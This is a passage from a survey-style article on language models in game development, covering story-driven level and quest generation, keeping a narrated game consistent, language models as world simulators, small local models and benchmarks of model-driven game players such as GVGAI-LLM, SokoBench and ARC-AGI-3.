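The search had the best result in every row, but it optimized only walking distance. It didn't take a story as input, and Huang and colleagues didn't measure whether its maps matched one or ask players whether longer walks were more fun. Its advantage is similar to that of the zigzag mazes in *Agentic PCG*, which also had very long routes and little else. The result does show that a simple search is the better tool when a designer cares only about a countable property of the map.

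The automatic scores for story coherence are weaker evidence than they appear. A model wrote a new story from the blocks in a finished level, and another model scored how similar it was to the original story. GPT-4 Turbo got 0.90 and GPT-4o mini 0.84. Huang and colleagues didn't report the score for a level paired with the wrong story, which might also be high if a model's fantasy adventures all resemble each other.

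### Lighting a forest

Word2World and Word2Minecraft change the map to suit the story but keep the player's actions fixed. Zhou, Basavatia and colleagues (2025), in *STORY2GAME*, had a model write the actions too. The game is a text adventure, in which the player types commands. GPT-4o mini first writes a story of 5 to 18 actions. It then states for each action what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards:

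```
burn the notebook with a match
needs:    player in living room
          player has notebook and match
          notebook.burned = False
changes:  notebook.burned = True
```

The system turns these lines into code that lets the game check story events, so the player can't burn a notebook they don't have.

Zhou and colleagues tested 32 stories by carrying out their actions in order. Between 93% and 97% of the actions worked, depending on the length of the story, and 24 stories had no failures. The most common error was inconsistent naming. The model would write "key" in one place and "metallic key" in another, and the program couldn't determine whether they were the same object. Deleting all adjectives doesn't help, because a story may have a brass key and an iron key. The failures seem to have clustered in a few stories. Among the longest stories, with 14 or more actions each, 94% of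 actions worked. If failures were independent, fewer than half of those stories would be expected to have none, but six of the eight had none. One confused name may spoil several actions, which would explain the clustering.

If the player or an object was in the wrong room, the program moved it to the right one before trying the action, so a story could pass the test even if a real player would never find the key.

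STORY2GAME also writes new actions during play, when a player tries something the story doesn't include. Of 90 such actions, about 80% produced working code, but the researchers judged that only about 60% did what a person would expect. In one of their examples, dropping a bag marks it as dropped but leaves it in the player's inventory, so it follows the player from room to room.

"Illuminate the forest with the flashlight" fails instead because the forest is a room, and rooms in this game have no properties. Zhou and colleagues left them out so that a player couldn't set a room to "destroyed" and make it impassable. The model therefore has nowhere to record that the forest is now lit. Adding a property `forest.lit` would not be enough. The command for looking around would have to check it, and hidden objects would need a rule that makes them visible when it is true. Otherwise the game would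 print that the forest is bright, but nothing in the forest would change.

The smuggling quest has a similar problem. A condition on the action "accuse Odra" could require the logbook, but it wouldn't stop the innkeeper from naming her, because the game's state doesn't include the meaning of his reply. To prevent that, each reply would need its own conditions, like the notes described above.

### Different settings, the same story

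Nasir and colleagues list one limitation of Word2World as its stories following almost the same events in different settings. The instructions probably contributed. In Word2Minecraft, the prompt requires a protagonist, an antagonist and eight objectives, one of which is to defeat the antagonist. But people make the same complaint about stories that models write with far more freedom.

*Echoes in AI* (2025) measured how often plot elements recur when a model writes many stories from the same prompt. The model-written stories with the lowest scores were either bland or full of plot elements that sounded rich but often recurred in other outputs. Many also rushed to an ending and left the suspense unresolved.

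The clearest recent measurement is *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, June 2026). D K and Hatzel took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where people write short stories on a suggested idea. For each prompt, they collected two human stories and had ten models write two stories each. A judge then compared a reference story with two others on the same prompt and picked the one whose plot was closer to the reference.

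The judge matched a human reference story to another human's story, rather than a model's, only 30.8% of the time. The rate would be about 50% if human and model stories were equally varied. Two people given the same idea usually wrote stories that were less alike than a person's story and a model's. When the reference came from a model, the judge matched it to a human story over another model's in only 9% to 17% of cases. Most models' stories matched another story by the same model 80% to 90% of the time. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

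Models resemble individual people more closely than people resemble each other, possibly because the models write something like an average story. Three human stories at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1 are all 1 apart, but a story in the middle is only 0.58 from each of them. Such a story can be perfectly good on its own, and the similarity becomes a problem only when someone reads several.

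GPT-5 broke each story down into themes, actions and outcomes, and another program compared the results. People also judged 100 of the comparisons, and the automatic method agreed with them 82% of the time.

D K and Hatzel then tried two common remedies. In the first, they gave each model all the earlier stories, including those by other models, and told it to write something as different as possible. Each model's stories became less alike but stayed much closer to other models' stories than to human ones. In the second, they raised the temperature of three versions of OLMo 3 7B, a small open model. This helped only the version that hadn't yet been trained on people's preferences. Preference training seems to narrow what a model writes, and sampling more randomly afterwards doesn't undo this.

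D K and Hatzel's prompts were short ideas from a forum, while a game designer can supply a world, a cast and a theme. They didn't test such detailed briefs, which might produce more varied plots. Similarity across stories also does little harm to a studio that needs only one story to edit and ship, but it matters much more for a game that generates new quests for every player. Borawski and colleagues' diversity scores don't show whether their pipeline repeats itself across runs, because they rate how much the characters and quests differ within one run. Nobody compared the 20 worlds with each other, and repetition is probably greatest in the first stage, which has only a genre or theme to go on.

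A third reply is that some kinds of sameness are easy to fix. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied names such as Elara and Elias, which models use far more often than human writers do. They generated 44,782 stories with 20 models and calculated the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name:

$$\mathrm{SR}=\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

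Here $N$ is the number of characters and $c_i$ is how many have name $i$. If four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six all have different names, the result is $12/90$, or 13%. If a designer bans Elara and the model calls the same four characters Mira, the result is still 13%. This is roughly what happened when Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave models a list of banned names. The models repeated new names instead, and the share of names used by real people fell by more than half.

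Their own method worked much better. The model writes the story with placeholders and then proposes five sets of names, each with a probability. A program gives each set a score $s_i$ for how often its names have appeared before, and picks a set with a chance proportional to

$$\hat p_i\,e^{-\lambda s_i},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the model's probability and $\lambda$ sets how strongly repetition counts. With $\lambda=10$, a set containing Elara with a probability of 0.6 and a score of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.03. A fresh set with a probability of only 0.1 and a score of 0 gets 0.10, so the program is about three times as likely to choose it. Across all models, the chance of a shared name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Most of the improvement came from asking for several options at once, before any counting.

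A program can cut out, count and replace a name without changing the rest of the story, but this is harder to do with a plot. Replacing the final battle with the sorceress would mean rewriting the quests that lead up to it, and a program may miss a repeated plot told in different words. Mozo Quesada and colleagues leave variety beyond names as an open problem.

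## Characters and stories generated during play

When a model writes a game's story during play, the player is the first person to read it. Players also steer the story in their own words and may try things nobody planned for, but the model's replies still have to agree with everything established earlier.

### A flare that burns twice

Suppose a language model narrates a cave expedition. The player starts with one flare and a guide called Bram, who can read the old inscriptions. The last two columns show what should be true at each point in the story.

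| Turn | What happens in the text | Flares left | Bram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The party enters the cave | 1 | alive |
| 2 | The player burns the flare to cross a ledge | 0 | alive |
| 4 | A rope bridge snaps and Bram falls to his death | 0 | dead |
| 9 | The player lights "the other flare", and red light fills the cave | 0 | dead |
| 10 | By that light, Bram reads an inscription | 0 | dead |

The error at turn 9 starts with the player's wording, which assumes a second flare. The narrator could have had the player reach into an empty pack, but models often accept a player's claim even when it contradicts the story. From then on, the transcript supports both versions. The player does not prompt the error at turn 10. Someone has to read the inscription, the text has introduced Bram as the person who reads inscriptions, and only one sentence, six turns earlier, reports his death.

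Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, measured how often a language model fails to keep a story consistent during play. They turned 100 film synopses into interactive stories, each with a list of starting facts and plot conditions, such as a betrayal that may come only after an alliance. One model narrated, a second played a character who tried to rush or break the plot, and a third checked every reply against the facts so far. A run ended when the narrator contradicted a fact, broke a plot condition or ignored the player's action, or after 100 turns.

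GPT-5.2, the best of six narrators, kept 42% of its stories intact for 20 turns, which corresponds to a failure risk of about 4% per turn. The most common failure was contradicting a fact, which happened in 40% to 68% of runs depending on the model. A narrator can avoid contradictions by letting little happen. GPT-5.2 covered 10% of the plot on average, while DeepSeek-V3.2 covered 15% in half as many turns.

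The hostile player accounts for part of the failure rate. With a cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini lasted 46 turns on average instead of 22. Even so, only 19 of its 100 stories reached the turn limit without a failure.

### Putting the past in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to include the whole session in every prompt. If each turn adds 200 tokens, the model will have read about a million tokens in total by turn 100, although providers can make repeated text cheaper by caching it. The model must also infer from the prose at every turn that the flares are gone. Ma and colleagues' plain narrators had to reconstruct the state of the world from the dialogue in this way, so their failure rates show how well the remedy works.

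Retrieval keeps the prompt short: a program stores notes on past events and picks a few for each new prompt. In Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of model-driven characters living together, the program ranks notes by relevance, recency and importance. Generative Agents reports that the characters still missed some relevant memories and embellished others. In the cave, ranking by recency could do harm, because after turn 9 the newest note about a flare is the false one.

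Ma and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with HiAgent, a memory system that compresses earlier events into summaries. The average story lasted 30 turns instead of 22, and the share of runs that broke a plot condition fell from 26% to 4%. But the share with contradicted facts hardly changed (60% and 59%), and the narrator ignored the player's action in 38% of runs, up from 13%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the summaries lost the details of what the player had just done.

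Another model can check the player's request before the narrator acts on it. PANGeA, a system for role-playing games, combines such a check with retrieval. It correctly handled 98% to 99% of synthetic test requests from ten scenarios, according to Luo and colleagues. *CriticaLLM* (2026) presents an automated game master for *Dungeons & Dragons* that includes a judge model, which its developers tested against 11 kinds of attack that players could use to force an outcome. A check on requests could stop the second flare, but it would not prevent Bram's return, because no one asked for him.

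### A record outside the text

A program can also store the state separately, as `flares = 0` and `Bram = dead`, and include it in every prompt. This record is short and unambiguous, but something has to update it. *Dungeons and Dragons as a Dialog Challenge for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) fine-tuned a model to do this from written play sessions, and the model got the complete state right 58% of the time. *You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth* (2024) instead gave the game master functions to call, like those LLMaker uses to build dungeons. One rolls dice, another adds an item to the player's inventory, and a third handles the use of an item. If the model calls the third function for a flare, the program can detect that there are none.

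Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *State-Grounded Conditioning*, measured the effect of a separate record in a deployed Tencent product, a coach that talks to players as they go through a series of competitive matches. The failures that shaped its design included recommending pets the player didn't own and apologising for the lack of pets the player did own. One reply stated both that all the required pets were available and that one was missing. The revised coach works in four steps:

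1. A model classifies the request. As soon as it has done so, a lookup table with about 50 entries starts the tools that fetch the player's current data, while the model is still writing an opening phrase.
2. A second model call lists what the player asked for, and ordinary code compares the list with the player's inventory. If a required pet is missing, the code blocks praise for that part of the line-up and requires an explanation.
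3. Another program looks at the last 20 turns and removes recently given advice from the options.
4. The model writes the reply from these results.

People then judged about 1,000 replies from 200 sessions:

| Set-up | Replies that fit the player's situation | Sessions with no bad reply | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 61.1% | 20.0% | 2.3 s |
| Agent with tools | 69.8% | 26.5% | 6.1 s |
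| Full system | 96.7% | 83.5% | 1.5 s |

A session had about five scored replies. If each is right 96.7% of the time, all five will be right in about 85% of sessions, close to the measured figure. The instructions-only set-up had no tools for looking up the inventory, so the agent is the fairer comparison. The system's drawback is that its rules cover only this game, and somebody has to extend them for every new kind of request.

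### Commands that the engine can refuse

A stricter arrangement uses the model only to translate what players write. In *IF:CARGO*, a puzzle game presented by Hsu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), players program robots by writing a condition and an action in their own words. GPT-5.5 turns each sentence into a rule with a fixed format, containing a condition, an action, the robot it applies to and optional details such as a direction or number of steps. The engine checks that the rule uses only the game's existing mechanics and then runs it without the model. In the cave example, the player's sentence would become a command to use a flare, which the engine would reject.

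The engine can check whether a rule is legal but not whether it matches what the player meant, so players have to work out whether a failure came from their plan, their wording or the translation. Of the 24 people who tried the game, 14 said they checked the logic of their own instructions when a robot did something unexpected. Five named slow responses as the worst part of the experience, and four named the limits on what instructions could do.

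Hsu and colleagues found that timed commands, several robots and rule priorities were the most demanding for players. Yet the first level with several robots took 1.04 attempts on average, the fewest of all eight, and the next one took 4.04. The design of the individual puzzles probably mattered as much as the mechanic. The study didn't compare free text with menus or report how often the model mistranslated a rule.

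Commands also cover only what the engine tracks. Bram came back in a descriptive sentence that issues no command, so the engine would have nothing to refuse. To catch him, a program has to compare the characters in each draft with the record before the player reads the draft, which makes the player wait. Luo and colleagues point out that in spoken dialogue, the game can't quietly revise a sentence after a character has said it.

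### The model as the game engine

A language model could also do the game engine's job of working out what each action changes. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) made the first careful measurement of this ability in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* They gave GPT-4 the complete state of a small text game, the game's rules and one action, and asked for the next state. The test covered 31 games and about 3,000 steps.

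When a step should have changed the game state, GPT-4 predicted the whole new state correctly at most 59.9% of the time. It predicted the direct result of an action, such as a tap being on after someone turns it, in up to 77.1% of cases. For changes that follow without further action, such as a cup filling under the tap, the best figure was 49.7%. At 59.9% per step, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is under 1%, although real sessions also include steps that change nothing, which are easier to predict. Four of the researchers did the same task for the five games GPT-4 found hardest and averaged 80%, compared with GPT-4's 49%. They had chosen steps so that GPT-4 would fail about half of them, so these scores don't show how large the gap would be in ordinary play.

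Training on the games helps a lot. In *RLVR-World* (2025), a model with only 1.5 billion parameters came close to GPT-4's overall score on the same benchmark, though it was still behind on steps that change the state. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, compared prompting with fine-tuning in several text environments. The table gives the share of next states that matched the real environment's text exactly:

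| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |

A prompted model may predict the right change but word it differently from the game, and exact matching counts that as an error. Some of the gain from examples and training therefore comes from learning the game's phrasing. Li and colleagues also needed 40,000 recorded sessions per environment, and 70,000 for WebShop. A developer who can record that many sessions already has a working engine, so the method is of little use for a game that doesn't exist yet.

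The latest test, in *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers longer stretches of story. A model reads a story in instalments and has to carry out its events through tool calls on an explicit world state. For example, if a courier hands a guard a card and the guard opens a gate with it, the model must make the handover happen first, not just leave the gate open at the end. The eight models tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen-3.8-Max, completed 69% to 81% of the required items but got only 51% to 74% of the causes, order and timing right. They did worst on causal links, getting an average of 68% right when the world came with ready-made objects and rules, and 36% when they had only a map.

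In a second task, the models predicted how a world would develop. With only rough descriptions of the rules and no feedback, their accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.27 in the first stretch to 0.04 in the last. When they got the true state after every step, their accuracy fell only from 0.43 to 0.39. This supports keeping the state in a program and showing it to the model every turn, even with models from 2026.

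Some systems replace the game engine with a network that generates each frame from the player's inputs. *MultiWorldBench* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested three of these on *Minecraft*. In 50 cases, one player placed or destroyed a block, and another player later returned to the spot. The change was correct and still visible in 43 cases with the real game engine, but in only four with the best network and one with the worst. Some cases failed because the network never made the edit, so the scores don't measure forgetting alone. Averaged over all ten abilities in the test, the best network scored 21 out of 100 and the real engine 92.

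### One small model for one job

Most of these systems depend on a large model, usually run on a company's servers. Munk, Valdivia and Burelli (2026), in *High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models*, argue against this for single-player games because the game would need an internet connection, its running costs would be hard to predict, and a feature could break or change when the provider shuts down or replaces the model. The Science Birds competition showed that last risk when GPT-3.5's formatting changed within six months. They also doubt that a single prompt can hold everything a story requires, and propose several small models that each do one narrow task on the player's own machine.

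DefameLM is a proof of concept that generates text for one task in a hypothetical medieval role-playing game. The player collects damaging information about a rival and takes it to a scribe, who writes a poster for the market square. In about 150 words, the poster must include one or two pieces of information, appeal to a given audience and use a given comic angle, such as bad fashion sense. Ordinary code updates the characters' reputations, so the generated text doesn't determine who wins.

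To make training data, a program picked a character's country, faction, occupation and so on from lists, with each choice limiting the next. GPT-4o-mini filled in the free-text descriptions, and GPT-4o wrote the posters. Munk and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on 1,440 of the resulting 1,800 input-poster pairs and kept the other 360 for testing. They also made smaller copies of the model by storing its parameters in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16.

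GPT-4o judged each poster against seven criteria, and a poster had to pass all of them. Munk also scored posters for 100 of the prompts by hand.

| | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2.48 GB | 1.32 GB | 0.81 GB | |
| Passed GPT-4o's check | 92.5% | 94.2% | 78% | 98% |
| Passed Munk's moderate standard | 80% | 80% | 53% | 92% |
| Passed Munk's strict standard | 35% | 45% | 20% | 67% |
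| Median time to a passing poster | 4.8 s | 2.5 s | 2.1 s | |

The times assume that the game generates posters until one passes. If a share $p$ of the attempts for a given input succeed, the expected time is

$$t = t_{\text{load}} + \frac{t_{\text{attempt}}}{p}.$$

To estimate $p$, Munk and colleagues generated 100 posters for each of 50 inputs, and at least one attempt succeeded for every input. On a gaming PC, the 4-bit version takes 1.1 seconds to load and 0.7 seconds per attempt. Its median input needs 1.37 attempts, or 2.1 seconds including loading. The 4-bit version is faster than the 8-bit version despite failing more often, but under Munk's strict standard it is slower, taking 4.5 seconds while the 8-bit version takes 3.6.

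Some players would wait longer than these averages. The hardest input for the 4-bit version needed 5.9 attempts on average. At that rate, about one player in six would still have no passing poster after ten attempts, which take roughly eight seconds. Munk and colleagues aim for about five seconds.

The larger gap is that an offline game currently has no judge to decide when to stop retrying, as Munk and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4o did the checking in the cloud, and the times don't include that step. Without a judge, the player gets the first attempt, which for the 8-bit version fails Munk's moderate standard one time in five.

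DefameLM also avoids the problem of the cave rather than solving it, because each poster is a single text written from facts that the game supplies, with no earlier turn to contradict. Invented details are also acceptable in a smear campaign. In the printed example, the comic angle is bad family lineage, and the 16-bit version makes fun of the rival's blundering ancestors, although the input contains nothing about them. In a quest, the same kind of invention could send the player looking for a family that doesn't exist.

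Repetition may be a problem in a long game. For one input, the 16-bit and 8-bit versions produced the same nickname and subtitle. Every poster also attacks the rival, then appeals to the audience, then praises the sender. Munk and colleagues mention the risk of repetition but didn't measure variety. They found quality dropped for names unlike those in the training data.

A comparison with cloud models was outside the study's scope. The study also doesn't test the small model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much the training contributed. Luo and colleagues mention another local system, GARP, which runs about 20 characters on a three-billion-parameter model and takes 10 to 15 seconds for a full response. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but that delay would be hard to hide in conversation.

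### When a wrong answer costs the player

Errors matter more when the generated text affects who wins. Johnson, Thethi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Game Development*, collected reflections from students who had built two games around language models. In one game, *Wizdom Run*, players upload their study notes, and a model turns the notes into multiple-choice questions. Correct answers restore the energy needed to cast spells.

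One developer recalled a simple maths question in which none of the options was correct, so the player could only lose. Others noticed that some "hard" questions were as easy as the easy ones and that the right answer was repeatedly in the same position, which players could exploit. One worried that with wrong answers in the game, players would be "just trying to figure out how the AI thinks" instead of learning. The developers got the game to run reliably by requiring a fixed output format, but this did not ensure that every question had a right answer. The evidence consists of five short accounts by people who made the games, and none from outside players.

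Studies with players show other drawbacks. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment with 130 people in which those who typed freely and got generated replies felt more autonomous than those who chose from scripted options. They also reported more mental effort and less trust, and their overall ratings of the game were no better. In *Minecraft*, 28 people spent half an hour on a quest with two characters run by GPT-4. Players sometimes had to describe things the characters couldn't see, and only 25% finished the quest. GPT-4 was limited and received limited information about the game, so newer characters may do better.

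Speed also affects how a character comes across. In a simulated role-playing conversation with 34 participants, words appearing slowly hurt the impression more than a long wait before the first one. A mobile match-three puzzle game on Google Play avoided the wait by keeping three generated levels in reserve. Its players completed 55% of the levels they started when GPT-4 chose the settings and 35% when the settings were random. But the two groups already differed on the first level, before GPT-4 had any record of how they played, so personalisation can't fully explain the gap.

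PUBG Ally is the largest deployment with reported player responses in Luo and colleagues' survey. The shooter *PUBG* offered this AI teammate in a two-week public beta in June 2026. A speech and language model on the player's device handles the conversation, while a conventional program carries out the actions and reacts when the model would be too slow. When surveyed players who had used it were asked about recommending it, favourable answers exceeded unfavourable ones by 25 percentage points. The player survey covers first impressions and doesn't show whether the teammate helped players win or whether they would keep playing with it.

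## Game-playing agents made from a prompt

Many of the generators described so far rely on an artificial player to try out a level or a set of rules. Programmers usually wrote these players by hand, as search programs. A general-purpose model can also provide the player, either by reading the game state and choosing every move itself or by writing a program once that then plays the game.

### Two players for one level

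Here again is the Sokoban level with a ten-move solution:

```
#######
#-----#
#-###-#
#--$.@#
#######
```

A model that chooses its own moves works in a loop. A program puts the rules, the allowed moves and the current board into a prompt, the model replies with a move such as "up", and the game carries it out and returns a new board. With one move per reply, this level takes at least ten calls to the model.

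The goal is next to the player and the box is just beyond it, so "left" looks like a sensible first move. A second step left pushes the box away from the goal, which the player can still fix by going around through the top corridor. A third step pushes the box into the corner, and the level can no longer be solved. If the prompt contains only the current board, the model must also make a new plan on every call. When the player is halfway along the top corridor, the board doesn't show which way it was going.

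The second kind of player is a program that the model writes from the rules and the board format. For Sokoban the obvious choice is breadth-first search, which ScriptDoctor used. In this level the player and the box share 12 squares, so there are at most 12 × 11 = 132 positions, which the program can check in a fraction of a second. The same program solves other small levels without another call to the model. It fails if the model got a rule wrong, and large levels can have too many positions to search.

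### Nine models on six arcade games

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of the first kind of player. It connects language models to 118 small games written in VGDL. At every step, the model gets the rules in English, the board as characters, the meaning of each character, the avatar's position and the possible actions. It gets no examples and no record of earlier steps, and the game pauses until the model replies.

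GPT-4o-mini tried 540 levels of these games twice each. It won about 10% of its attempts and never won on 477 of the levels. Li and colleagues then gave six of the games to nine models, with five levels per game and five attempts per level. They also ran three search agents, which plan by trying out moves in a copy of the game, and two agents that use standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. The table shows win rates for some of these models and agents. *Sokoban* here means computer-generated levels, and *RealSokoban* means puzzles by human designers.

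| Player | *Aliens* | *Escape* | *Zelda* | *Sokoban* | *RealSokoban* | *Boulderdash* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 36% | 8% | 28% | 4% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 80% | 44% | 72% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R3.2 | 28% | 60% | 64% | 56% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 96% | 76% | 68% | 4% | 0% |
| Search agent (olets) | 100% | 68% | 76% | 24% | 0% | 56% |
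| Search agent (tree search) | 100% | 0% | 24% | 40% | 0% | 28% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 64% | 12% | 8% | 12% | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the search agents were the strongest overall. But if each game counts equally, Gemini 3 Flash and the search agent olets, which once won an international competition for such agents, both average exactly 54%. The search agents were better at shooting aliens, while the best models were better at puzzles, where a search that looks only a short way ahead can easily miss the solution.

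None of the nine models won a single game of *Boulderdash*, in which the player digs through a large level while avoiding fast enemies and boulders that fall when undermined. A model that won one attempt in ten would still lose all 25 attempts about 7% of the time, so one model's zero would be weak evidence that it rarely wins, but zeros from all nine are strong evidence that the models generally do. The game is hard for every kind of player, and even olets lost nearly half its attempts.

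Some losses came from very simple errors. Models repeatedly walked into a wall when the key they were trying to reach was on the other side. Losing attempts contained 137 consecutive steps of this kind on average, compared with 14 in winning ones. Some models also failed to recognize their own avatar after it picked up a key. Its symbol changes at that point, and they treated the new symbol as an unrelated object, although the prompt explained both symbols.

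Adding a short history of states and actions had mixed results. Llama 3.2 90B went from no wins in *Aliens* to 52%, perhaps because one picture of the board doesn't show which way the aliens are moving. But o3-mini fell from 52% to 16% in *Sokoban* with the history. Li and colleagues report that no effect of the history remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. That is hard to reconcile with the Llama result, because a rise from 0 to 13 wins in 25 attempts would happen by chance about three times in 100,000 if the attempts were independent.

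The English version of the rules may also have misled some models. Li and colleagues give the example `avatar key > killSprite`, which they translate as the key disappearing when the avatar touches it. The command removes the avatar, as it did in the maze games that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. The mistranslation is probably a slip in the write-up, because the better models won *Zelda*, a game about fetching a key, roughly three-quarters of the time.

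### Aids for seeing and remembering

Low scores can come from the way a model receives the game rather than from how well it plays. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) separates these by switching aids on and off. Without aids, the model mostly plays from screenshots. The perception aid replaces the picture of a grid with a table of objects and coordinates, such as "Box at (2,3)". The memory aid adds recent states and actions, along with lessons that o3 writes about past failures. The table gives scores in two of the six games:

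| Model and game | No aids | Memory | Text board | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, Sokoban | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sokoban | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o, Sokoban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini, *2048* | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *2048* | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
| GPT-4o, *2048* | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |

In Sokoban, two of these models improved with the text board but not with memory, so they had been failing to read the screenshot. In *2048*, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles, memory raised GPT-4o from far below random play to roughly the same level. Random moves score 100.4 in that game, with a spread of about 8 points between runs.

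The third aid is reasoning, which depends on the model. With the other aids on, all nine reasoning models scored points in Sokoban, while all four models without extended reasoning got zero. GPT-4o could read the board well as text but couldn't plan moves on it.

The test also illustrates the problem with famous games. In *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom drama whose dialogue is widely available online, the models whose replies most resembled fans' transcripts scored highest. This link disappeared after the researchers hid names, paraphrased the text and required reasoning.

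### Counting to fifty

*SokoBench*, from early 2026, tests planning in its simplest form. Each level is a corridor one square wide and 5 to 100 squares long, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a box in between. The only solution is to keep walking in one direction. GPT-5-mini, GPT-oss-120B and DeepSeek R1 saw one worked example, then had to write out every move in one reply.

Accuracy fell steadily once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. The explanation in *SokoBench* is that the models miscount. If a model slips with probability $p$ at each square, the chance of a perfect answer for a corridor of length $\ell$ is

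$$(1-p)^{\ell}.$$

With a slip rate of 2% per square, the chance of making no slips is 60% for 25 squares, 36% for 50 and 13% for 100. The formula doesn't predict GPT-5-mini's unusually good results at about 50 squares, which may be due to memorisation.

Giving GPT-5-mini a planning program helped only modestly. The model described the level in a formal language, and the program solved it. In 320 runs, only seven errors came from bad syntax. Most failures were valid descriptions of the wrong corridor, usually one of the wrong length, so the program correctly solved a different level. Vertical corridors, which have a line break after every square, were harder than horizontal ones.

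This tests writing a plan without seeing the board change, which most players don't have to do. In a loop, the model gets the new board after every move and only has to check whether the box has reached the goal. This kind of feedback helped GPT-6.1 on ordinary Sokoban levels. A short program would do even better, because an instruction like "push until the box is on the goal" doesn't require counting the pushes in advance.

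### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, places a model in a small turn-based game with a prompt that doesn't explain the controls or the goal, so the model has to discover both by acting. The score depends on whether the model succeeds and how many actions it takes. For comparison, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of the games.

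When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. GPT-5.4 got 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 got 0.25%. ARC Prize's *Results* then lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. Its November scores are 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2.

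Part of this rise comes from the software around the model. As The Decoder explains, ARC Prize's standard set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every action and kept only the notes it had chosen to write down. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported results for GPT-5.6 Sol with one setting that keeps the reasoning between moves and another that summarises old material instead of cutting it off. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

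ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly, but it has since begun reporting both kinds of result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | OpenAI's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
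| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

When GPT-6 Astra could keep its reasoning, the effort setting hardly mattered. When it couldn't, the model had to rebuild its understanding of the game from its notes, and more effort usually helped. ARC Prize published some of these notes, which use a private shorthand. For example, `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` is a plan to change the lengths of two moving parts.

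The set-up only partly explains GPT-6 Astra's high score, although Constantin (2026) attributes the score to it in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The model also scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where GPT-5.6 had scored 7.8% two months before. The higher figure is the relevant one for a developer who wants a player, since anyone who uses the model can turn these settings on. It is less useful for comparing companies, because *Results* doesn't state which set-up produced Fable 5.2's 97.72%. GPT-6's listed 99.95% suggests that the list uses companies' own set-ups, and Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% did come from one.

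In OpenAI's set-up and at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. According to Constantin, ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch. The two headline scores did not change, but more detailed figures like these may have.

Models have since overcome some limits that looked fundamental in 2025. Li and colleagues attributed the failures in their games to weaknesses in spatial reasoning and planning that better prompts could only reduce, and *SokoBench* called for changes to the models' architecture. A year later, the best models could work out unknown rules on a grid and carry out plans in fewer moves than most people. Smaller models haven't caught up. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%. But Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, which won ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3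 competition, reached 72.56% with a system that runs offline.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are turn-based and predictable, and each has a fixed goal. *Boulderdash* has enemies that move by themselves, so GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't prove that it would win at *Boulderdash*. However, the zeros predate GPT-6 Astra, and the newest of the nine models was Gemini 3 Flash.

### Popular games, and games that don't wait

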